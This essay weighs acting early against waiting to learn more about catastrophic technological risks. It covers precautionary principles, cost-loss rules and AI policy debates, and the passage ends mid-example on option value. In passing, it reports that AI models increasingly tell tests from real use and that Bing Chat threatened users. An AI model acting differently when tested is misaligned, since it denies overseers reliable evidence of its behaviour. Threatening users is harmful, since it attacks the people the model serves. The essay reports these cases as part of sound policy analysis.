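# Acting on Catastrophic Technological Risk When Time Is Short and Options Are Imperfect

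## The choice between acting early and waiting

A catastrophic technological risk is a chance that a technology causes mass death, lasting collapse or human extinction. Nuclear weapons carry such a risk, and many researchers think that engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence do too. Decision-makers in governments, companies and laboratories have limited time, and they usually have weak evidence and measures that work only in part. If they act now, they may pay for protection that nobody needed or commit to a poor measure, but if they wait for better evidence, it may come too late for any measure to work.

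Societies handle most dangers by trial and error. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says people learned to manage car accidents, earthquakes, epidemics and industrial disasters this way. His industrial examples include Chernobyl and Bhopal, the 1984 gas leak at an Indian pesticide plant. Each of these left survivors who could work out what had gone wrong. Bostrom contrasts them with existential risks, which would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. For those, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Strictly, that is true only of extinction and of a collapse without recovery. If an engineered pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could learn a great deal from it, but nobody would agree beforehand to so many deaths for the sake of that knowledge.

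There is little data on disasters that cannot be allowed to happen even once. An insurer can price house fires because many houses burn every year. No all-out nuclear war has ever happened, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of such a war were 1 percent a year, a world with nuclear weapons would still have about a 45 percent chance of getting through its first eighty years without one. Bostrom adds that people may find it hard to take these risks as seriously as they should because they have never witnessed such a disaster.

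Some measures are also available only for a limited time. In one of Bostrom's examples, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The work soon appeared in the open scientific literature. An editor or a funder could have held back the method only before publication.

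### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy researcher David Collingridge argued that people can still control a technology in its early stages, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

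Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless, and Genus and Stirling list several remedies. Decision-makers should prefer choices they can correct later, a quality Collingridge called corrigibility, and keep several technical options open. They should favour systems that tolerate mistakes, and many small units over a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. They may also avoid the biggest mistakes by studying similar decisions about other technologies, even when they know little about the one at hand.

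This is good advice for a technology whose failures are local and visible. A country with forty small power stations can close one that leaks. The advice helps less when the first serious failure could be the last, because people can correct an error only if someone survives and notices it. Collingridge also treats late control as expensive, but for some catastrophic risks it is impossible.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey of the science to which 96 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures taken on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared "or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI capabilities leap ahead. The report's evidence began to age before publication. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before the report came out in January,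 OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3. They included a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had thought out of reach until recently. Bengio added a note asking readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), explains more fully why the evidence comes slowly: tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and developers keep much of what they know private. It also describes the risks of acting early in stronger terms than the first edition did, saying that a premature measure may do harm and may become entrenched. One of its examples shows how a measure can become outdated. Some rules apply only to AI models whose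 developers used more than a set amount of computing power in training. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by using more computing power when it answers a question, which a threshold on training does not count. Collingridge worried about technologies that become hard to change, and the same can happen to the rules that govern them. Both editions describe the dilemma without recommending a policy.

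### Terms for judging the choice

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so. Judged *ex post*, by the outcome once the uncertainty is gone, the test never put humanity in that danger. Bostrom calls it the first man-made existential risk because he judges it *ex ante*, by the chances and information available when the builders made their choice. He holds that people can base their decisions only on the best estimate they have at the time. Whether others should judge the decision by that same estimate afterwards is a separate dispute.

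Decision-makers can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is action against a danger that was not real or not serious. The builders of the first atomic bomb would have made this mistake if they had cancelled its test for fear of igniting the atmosphere. A missed alarm is a failure to act in time against a real danger, as when a town ignores a sound flood warning and then floods.

An outcome is irreversible if it is impossible to undo, or impractical to undo in the time that matters. Two examples are the publication of the mousepox method and the release of an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such a model after release.

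Response time is the time between the decision to act and when the measure takes effect. Bengio and colleagues observe that major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. The longer the response time, the earlier the decision has to be made. If a measure will work only if it takes effect by the end of year five, and it needs three years to take effect, it has to be chosen by the end of year two.

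The hazard rate is the chance per month or year that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If one year in a hundred brought a nuclear war to a world that had so far avoided it, the hazard rate would be 1 percent a year. To get from a rate to a total risk, write h for the hazard rate and suppose that it stays steady. The chance of getting safely through a short interval of length d is about 1 − hd. A period t contains t/d such intervals, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − hd)^(t/d). As the intervals shrink, this approaches e^(−ht), where e is the constant 2.718. The probability of a catastrophe within the period is the remainder:

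P = 1 − e^(−ht)

A constant hazard of 1 percent a year gives a 9.5 percent chance of disaster over ten years, 39 percent over fifty and 63 percent over a century. For short periods, the probability is close to the annual hazard multiplied by the number of years, so a government that needs two years to bring in a measure against a 1 percent hazard runs a risk of about 2 percent in the meantime. Real hazards rarely stay constant, because crises raise them and good safeguards lower them. The probability then depends on the sum of the hazard over the period. If the hazard never falls, disaster becomes nearly certain in the long run, and avoiding it for a few years only postpones it. But getting through a dangerous period is worth a lot if the hazard will end with it.

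### A simple rule for when to act

Weather forecasters have a standard rule for how likely a loss must be before a costly measure is worth taking, although they use it for losses smaller than a catastrophe. Suppose a farmer can pay a cost C to protect a crop against a frost that would otherwise cause a loss of L. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a page by the US weather agency NOAA, assumes for simplicity that protection prevents the whole loss. Under that assumption, the farmer does best by acting whenever the forecast probability of frost is above C/L.

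Measures against catastrophe seldom work that well, so let r be the fraction of the loss that the measure removes, and let p be the probability of the catastrophe. Without the measure the expected loss is pL. With it, the decision-maker pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. Acting is cheaper when C + p(1 − r)L is less than pL, which comes to

p > C/(rL)

If a measure costs 1 unit and halves a loss of 1,000 units (C = 1, r = 0.5, L = 1,000), the threshold probability is 1/500, or 0.2 percent. At the same cost, a measure that removes only a tenth of the loss has a threshold of 1 percent. If the original measure cost 20 units, its threshold would be 4 percent. Even a poor measure can therefore be worth taking if it costs little and the loss is very large, so the fact that a measure would not fully work is, by itself, a weak objection.

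The Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) uses the same arithmetic to score forecasts after the event. It adds C for each time the user took protection, whether or not the bad weather came, and L for each miss, then divides the total by the number of occasions. With 500 separate decisions, each facing a danger of exactly 0.2 percent, acting every time costs 500 units. On average one catastrophe occurs, and the measure saves 500 of the 1,000 units at stake, so it breaks even. The other 499 times, it will look wasteful to anyone judging by the outcome. Forecasters would call all 499 false alarms, but they are not false alarms under the narrower definition above, because the danger was real each time even though the catastrophe did not happen.

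In *Predictability and Economic Value* (2003), Richardson uses the simplest form of this model to explain what a forecast is worth, and concedes that it has obvious limitations even for that purpose. The limitations are greater for catastrophic risks, and most of the disagreement starts with them.

The rule treats the choice as one between now and never, so it leaves out what can be learned by waiting. Someone organising an outdoor event for Saturday can look at the forecast on Thursday and put off the decision until Friday, which is sensible if Friday's forecast will be much better and cancelling a day later costs little more. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. Deadlines are a reason to act sooner. Waiting is harmless while the measure remains available, but if it takes three years to work and the chance to use it closes in three, delaying the decision amounts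 to deciding against it.

L is also hard to set. The 1,000 in the example is arbitrary, and there is no agreed figure for human extinction. Bostrom notes that counting future generations multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how far one discounts future benefits. With a large enough factor, the threshold falls towards zero, and almost any conjecture would justify almost any expense. The rule also relies on averages. A farmer's good and bad luck roughly cancel over many frosts, but humanity can go extinct only once. Studies built on the cost-loss ratio assume a risk-neutral decision-maker, one who treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 units as no worse than the certain loss of one unit. Boucher, writing about flood forecasts, calls this an important flaw, and if so, it is surely a larger one for extinction.

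The formula also leaves out who bears C and who suffers L. Bengio and colleagues describe companies that risk losing market share if they delay a product for more safety tests, while many of the possible harms would fall on people outside the company. A firm that counts only its own losses in L will get a far higher threshold than a government that counts everyone's. Even if L includes everyone's losses, people can object that the risk is unfairly spread.

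The probability p is also hard to estimate. In NOAA's example, forecasters run a weather model 14 times and count how many of the runs predict the event. CAWCR expect users to choose their threshold from the past performance of such forecasts. Neither method is available for something that has never happened, so p has to be a judgement, and two careful people may differ about it by a factor of a hundred. Acting on a low threshold can also make later warnings less effective. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds a penalty to the standard model for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. On that view, C includes some harm to the next warning as well as the price of the measure.

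People who accept all of this arithmetic still hold five different positions. Advocates of precaution would act before the evidence is complete whenever the loss could be total. Others would postpone expensive or irreversible measures for as long as research can still improve the choice. A third group takes a middle position and would prepare now, agreeing in advance on triggers, the observations that will set off a response. A fourth would slow the technology itself so that protective work has time to catch up. A fifth would accept the risk and go ahead, because during a delay people would also die whom the technology could have saved.

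## The case for precaution when the loss could be total

Regulators once did little about asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives this as an example of what advocates of precaution want to avoid. They want decision-makers to act against a serious danger before anyone can prove it is real.

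Nearly all versions of the precautionary principle have the same three parts. The damage condition sets how bad the possible harm must be, the knowledge condition sets how much evidence of it is needed, and the remedy is what to do when both conditions are met. Steel gives two examples in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. One would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. The other would replace an activity with an alternative, where feasible, once there is some scientific evidence that it will lead to irreversible harm. The ban would stop far more activities, because almost anything might cause such harm.

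The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. This is usually read as requiring them to show to some agreed standard, but not beyond all doubt, that the activity is safe.

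In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called weak versions sensible, but he has also called them trivial, because nobody demands absolute proof before acting. Steel replies that even a weak version rules out decision methods that cannot reach a decision without reliable probabilities. The asbestos case also suggests that people do use missing proof as an excuse. Still, the Rio wording does not specify how much a government should give up for safety, so anyone who wants to stop a useful technology because it might destroy everything needs a further argument.

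### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue for precaution against a narrow class of risks. They borrow the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance, where it means a loss that cannot be recovered from. A gambler who has lost half his money can keep playing and perhaps win it back, but one who has lost everything can no longer play.

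The case for precaution starts with whether the harm can spread. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the mistake does not cause other pedestrians to repeat it. Road deaths add up from many separate events, so last year's total is a fair guide to next year's. In a tightly connected system, one failure can set off others, as in a pandemic or the financial crash of 2008, and a single event can do more harm than all earlier ones combined. Statisticians call the distribution of such losses fat-tailed, and past data can mislead people badly about it. Before the 2008 crash, for example, economists had named the preceding decades of stability "the great moderation".

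Taleb and colleagues leave local harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis and reserve precaution for harm that could spread through a whole system and never be reversed. They would therefore not apply the precautionary principle to small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from a meltdown stays local. They would apply it to genetically modified crops, which can cross-breed with wild plants and cannot then be separated from them. Their case is weakest on these crops. They explain how altered genes could spread and why planting one crop everywhere is risky, but say much less about how this could lead to humanity's ruin, which does not follow just because the harm reaches every country.

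Even a small risk of total loss becomes large if it is repeated often enough. At a steady hazard rate of 1 percent a year, a civilisation has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years. A smaller annual risk has the same effect over a longer period. A single gamble with a one in 10,000 chance of ruin seems reasonable, but whoever accepts it for that reason has the same reason to accept the next one. After 10,000 such gambles, the chance of survival is again about 37 percent. Risks from different sources also add up, so ten technologies that each carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year together carry a risk of about 1 percent a year.

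Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. That goes too far, because the gambles may stop or the risk may shrink. If the risk started at 1 percent and halved every year, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98 percent. A one-in-10,000 risk that people run only once remains one in 10,000. The argument does show that governments should judge all the risks they are prepared to run together, because each one will look acceptable by itself.

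It also changes what doubt about the science implies. Suppose a safety study puts the chance of ruin at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the study contains a serious error and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the study's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error. Doubt cannot lower the estimate by nearly as much, because one in a million is already close to zero. Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* uses this kind of asymmetry against climate sceptics: if the models are unreliable, the outcome could be better or worse than predicted, so people who distrust them should want more precaution. The effect is strongest when the original estimate is low. If a study put the chance of ruin at 50 percent, doubts about it could just as easily lower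 the figure.

Taleb and colleagues prefer to remove the source of the danger or to put up barriers that keep failures local. They warn against adding new interventions, whose side effects may also spread. This advice is easy to follow for a technology that nobody has built yet, but it helps little against an asteroid, since there is no human activity to stop.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues also treat the cost of ruin as infinite, because ruin lasts forever. Any nonzero chance of an infinite loss has an infinite expected cost, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Rendall's workshop draft on climate risk, *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017), explains why this fails as a guide to action. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring militarist governments to power and end in nuclear war. That is very unlikely,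 but if the loss is infinite, cutting emissions and not cutting them both have an infinite expected cost, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. The loss has to be treated as enormous but finite, so that its probability affects the result.

The economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known mathematical version of the worry in 2009. He had reviewed 22 climate studies and saw a small but significant chance of 10 or even 20 degrees of warming. His "dismal theorem" applies to dangers where people have too little data to rule out extreme outcomes. If the harm grows fast enough as its probability falls, the expected loss has no upper limit.

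Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of losing 2 units, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of losing 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected loss, so if the series never ends, the total is infinite. If each doubling of the loss were instead only a tenth as likely as the one before, the possibilities would add 1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on, for a total of only 1.25. The expected loss therefore depends on how quickly the probability of extreme outcomes falls, which limited data cannot establish.

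William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that such a catastrophe would require the climate to be improbably sensitive to emissions, the damage to be improbably high, and scientists and governments to stay improbably complacent as danger signs appeared. He also warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about infinitely bad outcomes. His point about complacency is reasonable for a climate that warms over decades, but weaker for an engineered pathogen, because the first clear danger sign could be the outbreak itself.

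Weitzman answered with a comparison to fire insurance. If one adviser says that a house hardly needs insuring and an equally credible one says that it does, the owner should not choose between them by tossing a coin. Rendall gives figures for a similar case, in which a policy costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 to the owner after a fire. One adviser puts the chance of fire at one in 10,000, the other at one in 1,000, and the owner thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the first is right. The policy is then worth about $230 a year, more than it costs, although it would be worth only $50 on the more credible adviser's figure.

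Rendall thinks Weitzman never meant a literally infinite loss, only one so large that small probabilities could dominate the decision. But then someone has to choose the largest loss to count, and the expected loss depends on that choice. In the doubling example, the expected loss is 20 units if the largest loss is about a million and 30 if it is about a billion. If each loss were three times the last instead of twice, the choice would matter far more. The theorem is a good reason to study the worst outcomes closely, but it does not determine how much to spend on avoiding them.

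### Choosing the option with the best worst case

When nobody can give trustworthy probabilities, one rule that still works is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. If one option yields either 7 or 6 units and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin requires choosing the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

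The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls's theory of justice. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, and they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options that maximin rejects must have outcomes that nobody could accept, and all the outcomes considered must be realistic. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where the premium is a small sure loss and going without could mean losing a home.

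Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy. If a cheap measure is sure to prevent a catastrophe, almost every decision rule recommends it, including the cost-loss rule from weather forecasting. Gardiner's conditions give little guidance when the measure is expensive or only partly effective. Greg Bognar, another critic, argues that maximin is unnecessary even in the easy case, because treating all the outcomes as equally likely and maximising the expected benefit would give the same answer. Defenders reply that equal probabilities are invented and make people think they know more than they do.

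Even so, there are reasons to give extra weight to bad outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which means assuming unfavourable probabilities when nobody can give precise ones, from risk avoidance, which means paying more attention to the worse scenarios. A decision-maker can have either attitude without adopting maximin, which means considering only the worst case.

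Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, also supports precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay without justification when the costs come now and the benefits much later. His third argument draws on the distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Unlike maximin, the first two arguments would apply even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, because they concern mistakes people make with them. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein gives irreversible harm a separate principle, under which regulators pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

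### When the precaution is risky too

Sunstein is better known for attacking strong precaution. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls it "literally paralyzing", because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. If any possible risk is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both building a technology and banning it.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example where even careful people could disagree about which choice is the cautious one. A lake seems to be dying, and a government can add iron acetate to it or do nothing. Scientists hold three opinions about what would happen. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5.

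| | Only the chemical can save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the better choice is to do nothing, because its worst result is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Another rule, minimax regret, is based on how far each choice could fall short of the best available one. Doing nothing could fall short by 7, when only the chemical can save the lake, but adding the chemical could fall short by at most 5, so under this rule it is better to add it. Hansson sides with maximin, but other writers on precaution prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that a cautious choice would lose.

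Defenders of precaution often answer Sunstein by setting a minimum standard of evidence. Steel points out that this is not enough because the dangers of the precaution may meet the standard too. He also requires proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass that test.

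Suppose a government wants to ban a line of research on dangerous viruses. If a mere possibility of mass death is enough to forbid an action, the precautionary principle forbids both the research and the ban, because the research might have led to a vaccine against a future pandemic. The government can raise the knowledge condition and require, for example, laboratory evidence that the work could produce a virus that spreads between people. If the research meets that condition and the ban does not, the principle forbids only the research. If there is equally good evidence that the ban would leave people exposed to a pandemic, the principle still forbids both, and the government has to look for another measure, such as allowing the work only in more secure laboratories.

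Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, found a deeper difficulty. Most defenders of the principle accept some trade-off between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods, since otherwise the tiniest extra risk would outweigh any benefit. One way to allow this is to ignore very small increases in risk, but that can make preferences circular. Suppose a government ignores increases below 0.1 percentage points. It could accept a policy that adds 0.09 points for a modest economic gain, then another, and so on. After 20 policies the risk is 1.8 points higher, and the government may prefer its starting point to where it has ended up, although it preferred every step to the one before.

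Another way is to ignore any risk below a fixed threshold. This avoids the circle, but many policies could each pose a risk below the threshold while their combined risk exceeded it. Stefánsson concludes that a government would have to assess every policy it will ever consider at the same time, which nobody can do. His proofs need only rough comparisons of likelihood, so using imprecise probabilities does not avoid the problem. They do depend on assumptions about rational choice, and Steel told him that he takes the results to show which of those assumptions to reject. That answer is possible but hard to accept, because one assumption at stake is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

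### Which threats count

Another objection, made in a Project Syndicate column, is that asteroids, plagues, wars and new ice ages are all possible, and nobody can pay to prevent every one of them regardless of cost. Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on the answer, which is that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm, not a far-fetched fantasy. Read also distinguishes real possibilities from merely logical ones. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that every inquiry has to take some things for granted, so nobody needs to disprove every outlandish story before getting on with life.

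Rendall's more specific test requires a well-theorised causal mechanism and good reason to think that acting is more dangerous than not acting, or the other way round. Greenhouse gases pass because both theory and evidence indicate that higher concentrations are more dangerous. Nuclear war also passes. A harder case, which Rendall adapts from Jon Elster, is the possibility that television signals might attract hostile visitors from space, for which the evidence is at best a flimsy analogy. Rendall would not dismiss every remote danger, however. He thinks it was reasonable for the physicist Arthur Compton to consider a chance of about three in a million that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

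Taleb and colleagues propose a different test, based on whether harm could spread through a system. They think scientists can judge this from how the system is connected, even if nobody can say what the harm would be. The difference matters most for new technologies, whose worst effects may be ones that nobody has thought of. Rendall's test doesn't justify precaution against such dangers until someone describes them. But the test Taleb and colleagues use could justify suspicion of a great many connected technologies, including ones that will never do serious damage. Rendall's test is the safer one for justifying a ban, because it gives critics a definite claim to check. A suspicion that harm could spread is reason enough for less drastic steps, such as more research or a trial that people can contain.

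### What remains undecided

The version of precaution that survives these objections is fairly modest. If a technology could credibly cause an irrecoverable loss, and a measure would greatly reduce that danger without imposing an unbearable burden or creating a comparable danger, decision-makers should not wait for proof before taking it. If several measures would do this equally well, they should choose the least burdensome.

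The word "bearable" is vague. Steel's efficiency requirement keeps down the cost of reaching a given level of safety, but does not set that level. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, argues that existential risks seem to justify unlimited spending, since it is always possible to study them further and the stakes outweigh everything else. He considers stopping once there is a "good enough" option. For example, a patient who already has a decent treatment can wait longer for safety tests of a new one than a patient who has none. But he has no full account of what is good enough when humanity is at stake, and slightly prefers spending limits set in advance, even if they are somewhat arbitrary.

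A bigger gap appears when every option carries some catastrophic risk. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, argue that climate policy is in this situation. Rawls could define the choices in his thought experiment exactly and include one whose worst outcome was acceptable. Governments cannot do that, because nobody knows in enough detail what a working global energy system without carbon emissions would look like, or how to build one in time. An ambitious policy might also provoke so much opposition that voters elect a government with no climate policy. Steigleder and colleagues conclude that people have to weigh the risks of the remedies as well as those of warming, a comparison that a precautionary principle seemed to make unnecessary.

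Stefánsson uses solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, to show what such weighing involves. It might make a warming catastrophe less likely, but it might also cause another disaster that nobody has foreseen. A version of the precautionary principle that condemns both using it and not using it is inconsistent, but rejecting that version does not settle which a government should choose. Someone has to judge whether geoengineering would reduce one danger more than it would increase the other, usually without exact figures for either. More research could improve that judgement, but the planet would keep warming in the meantime.

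## The case for waiting to learn more

People who favour waiting usually accept that a new technology may be dangerous, but they doubt that anyone can choose good restrictions before seeing how it behaves. They expect to choose better ones later. In the meantime, most would study the technology, watch how people use it and get better at repairing the damage when something goes wrong.

### Learning from error

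The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had recently published "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All" when a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Days later, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident had refuted him. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote. He argued that first models are rarely reliable and that people remove the faults as they gain experience. A society that allows fewer trials therefore finds and corrects fewer of its mistakes. If nobody could try anything without a guarantee against error, the steam engine would never have survived. Such a guarantee is also very expensive, because proving that no harm will occur means ruling out one imagined harm after another.

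Wildavsky described a choice between anticipation, which means preventing harms, and resilience, the capacity to overcome them afterwards. He wanted a balance of the two, but thought that anticipation had hidden drawbacks. It uses up resources that people would need to recover from a surprise, and it tends to put large organisations in charge, so a single mistaken response would apply everywhere. He recommended using a variety of energy sources. He wanted to develop solar power and keep nuclear power, but would have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a reference website, he similarly argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead manufacturers to replace it with one that nobody knows much about.

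Wildavsky also recognised an exception. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. Society would then have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky later argued that resilience is usually better, but still agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A gas release from one reactor fits his case for resilience, since engineers could study it and change other reactors. An engineered pandemic could easily fall under his exception. His argument is therefore a good reason to tolerate recoverable errors, but people first have to judge which errors are recoverable.

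Collingridge wanted to make more mistakes recoverable by design. He thought it more useful to keep a technology controllable after people depend on it than to get better at predicting its effects. In his case studies, he traces the loss of control to entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale. Long lead times delay the discovery of errors. If a power station takes ten years to build, a country may have ordered a dozen more before the first one shows its faults. Faults appear sooner in small units that enter service quickly, and fewer people depend on each unit.

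### Resilience instead of restrictions on AI

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan apply similar reasoning to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself and resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks. In a 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain why they are reluctant to restrict which models companies may release. Such restrictions fall on companies whose tools someone might misuse rather than on the people who misuse them, and they deprive everyone else of the tools' benefits. They are also hard to enforce, because AI has no bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear bomb, which is difficult to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions could keep dangerous capabilities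 from the public for a few months at most.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping websites. The response was to pay people who reported flaws, test software automatically and repair it faster, without restricting access to computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense, because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

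These proposals call for action before harm occurs. Screening works only if it is in place before somebody orders the parts of a pathogen, so it belongs to what Wildavsky called anticipation. Kapoor and Narayanan would delay only restrictions on the technology. They concede that many schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended, that the transition will not be smooth by default, and that governments have so far done little to build resilience. This last point weakens their case considerably, because a defence that has not been built cannot replace a restriction.

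The engineer who writes as "prof serious" (2026) argues in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* that rules against speculative harms can prevent the experiments that would show whether the harms are real, so the uncertainty that justified the rules persists. Such rules may also shape the design of an immature technology in ways that outlast the rules. The essay proposes an observatory with access to usage data and to reports of incidents and near misses. It would have a direct route to authorities that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use.

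Under this plan, the authorities could act on tests and near misses without waiting for anyone to be hurt. The plan also allows precautions against failures that have "a credible technical basis", so a lot depends on which dangers count as credible. Response time is the harder problem. An observatory helps if the first signs of trouble come well before the worst of it, as they often do with faulty software. If an extremely contagious pathogen escaped, the authorities might have only days to respond.

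### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and said that any approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and reply that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it will systematically neglect some dangers.

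Evidence about risk can be biased because companies decide what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Evidence can also be biased because some harms are easier to measure than others. A language model trained not to make openly prejudiced statements may still describe groups of people in subtly prejudiced ways that few tests detect. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues say this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

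Critics also suspect the motives behind some calls for evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of the California bill used similar language. This similarity is little proof of bad motives, since someone with good grounds for thinking a risk small would say the same. Critics also complain that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. A note that some affiliations were missing was later added to the article's website, and several authors have since declared theirs. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

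The reply is most useful where it distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, and many of them require only information, as nutrition labels do. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced systems, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. If a registration threshold is badly chosen, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, which is a minor harm.

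Casper and colleagues argue that reporting has to be compulsory because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. They quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later help someone who sues. One objection is that compulsory reports could lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

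By the middle of 2025, the researchers behind the 2024 article were recommending many similar measures. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal action, since testing a model's safeguards often requires breaking its terms of service. They also acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to delay action on tobacco and climate change. The two camps therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. They differ mainly over restrictions on what companies may build or release. Whether to postpone those restrictions depends on what governments would learn by waiting and what harm the delay would cause.

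### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Suppose a technology would yield 6 units of benefit in each of two periods but has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case using it at full scale would cause a single loss of 100 units. Allowing it immediately brings 12 units of benefit and an expected loss of 10, so the expected net benefit is 2. A government that had to decide now and could never change its mind would allow it.

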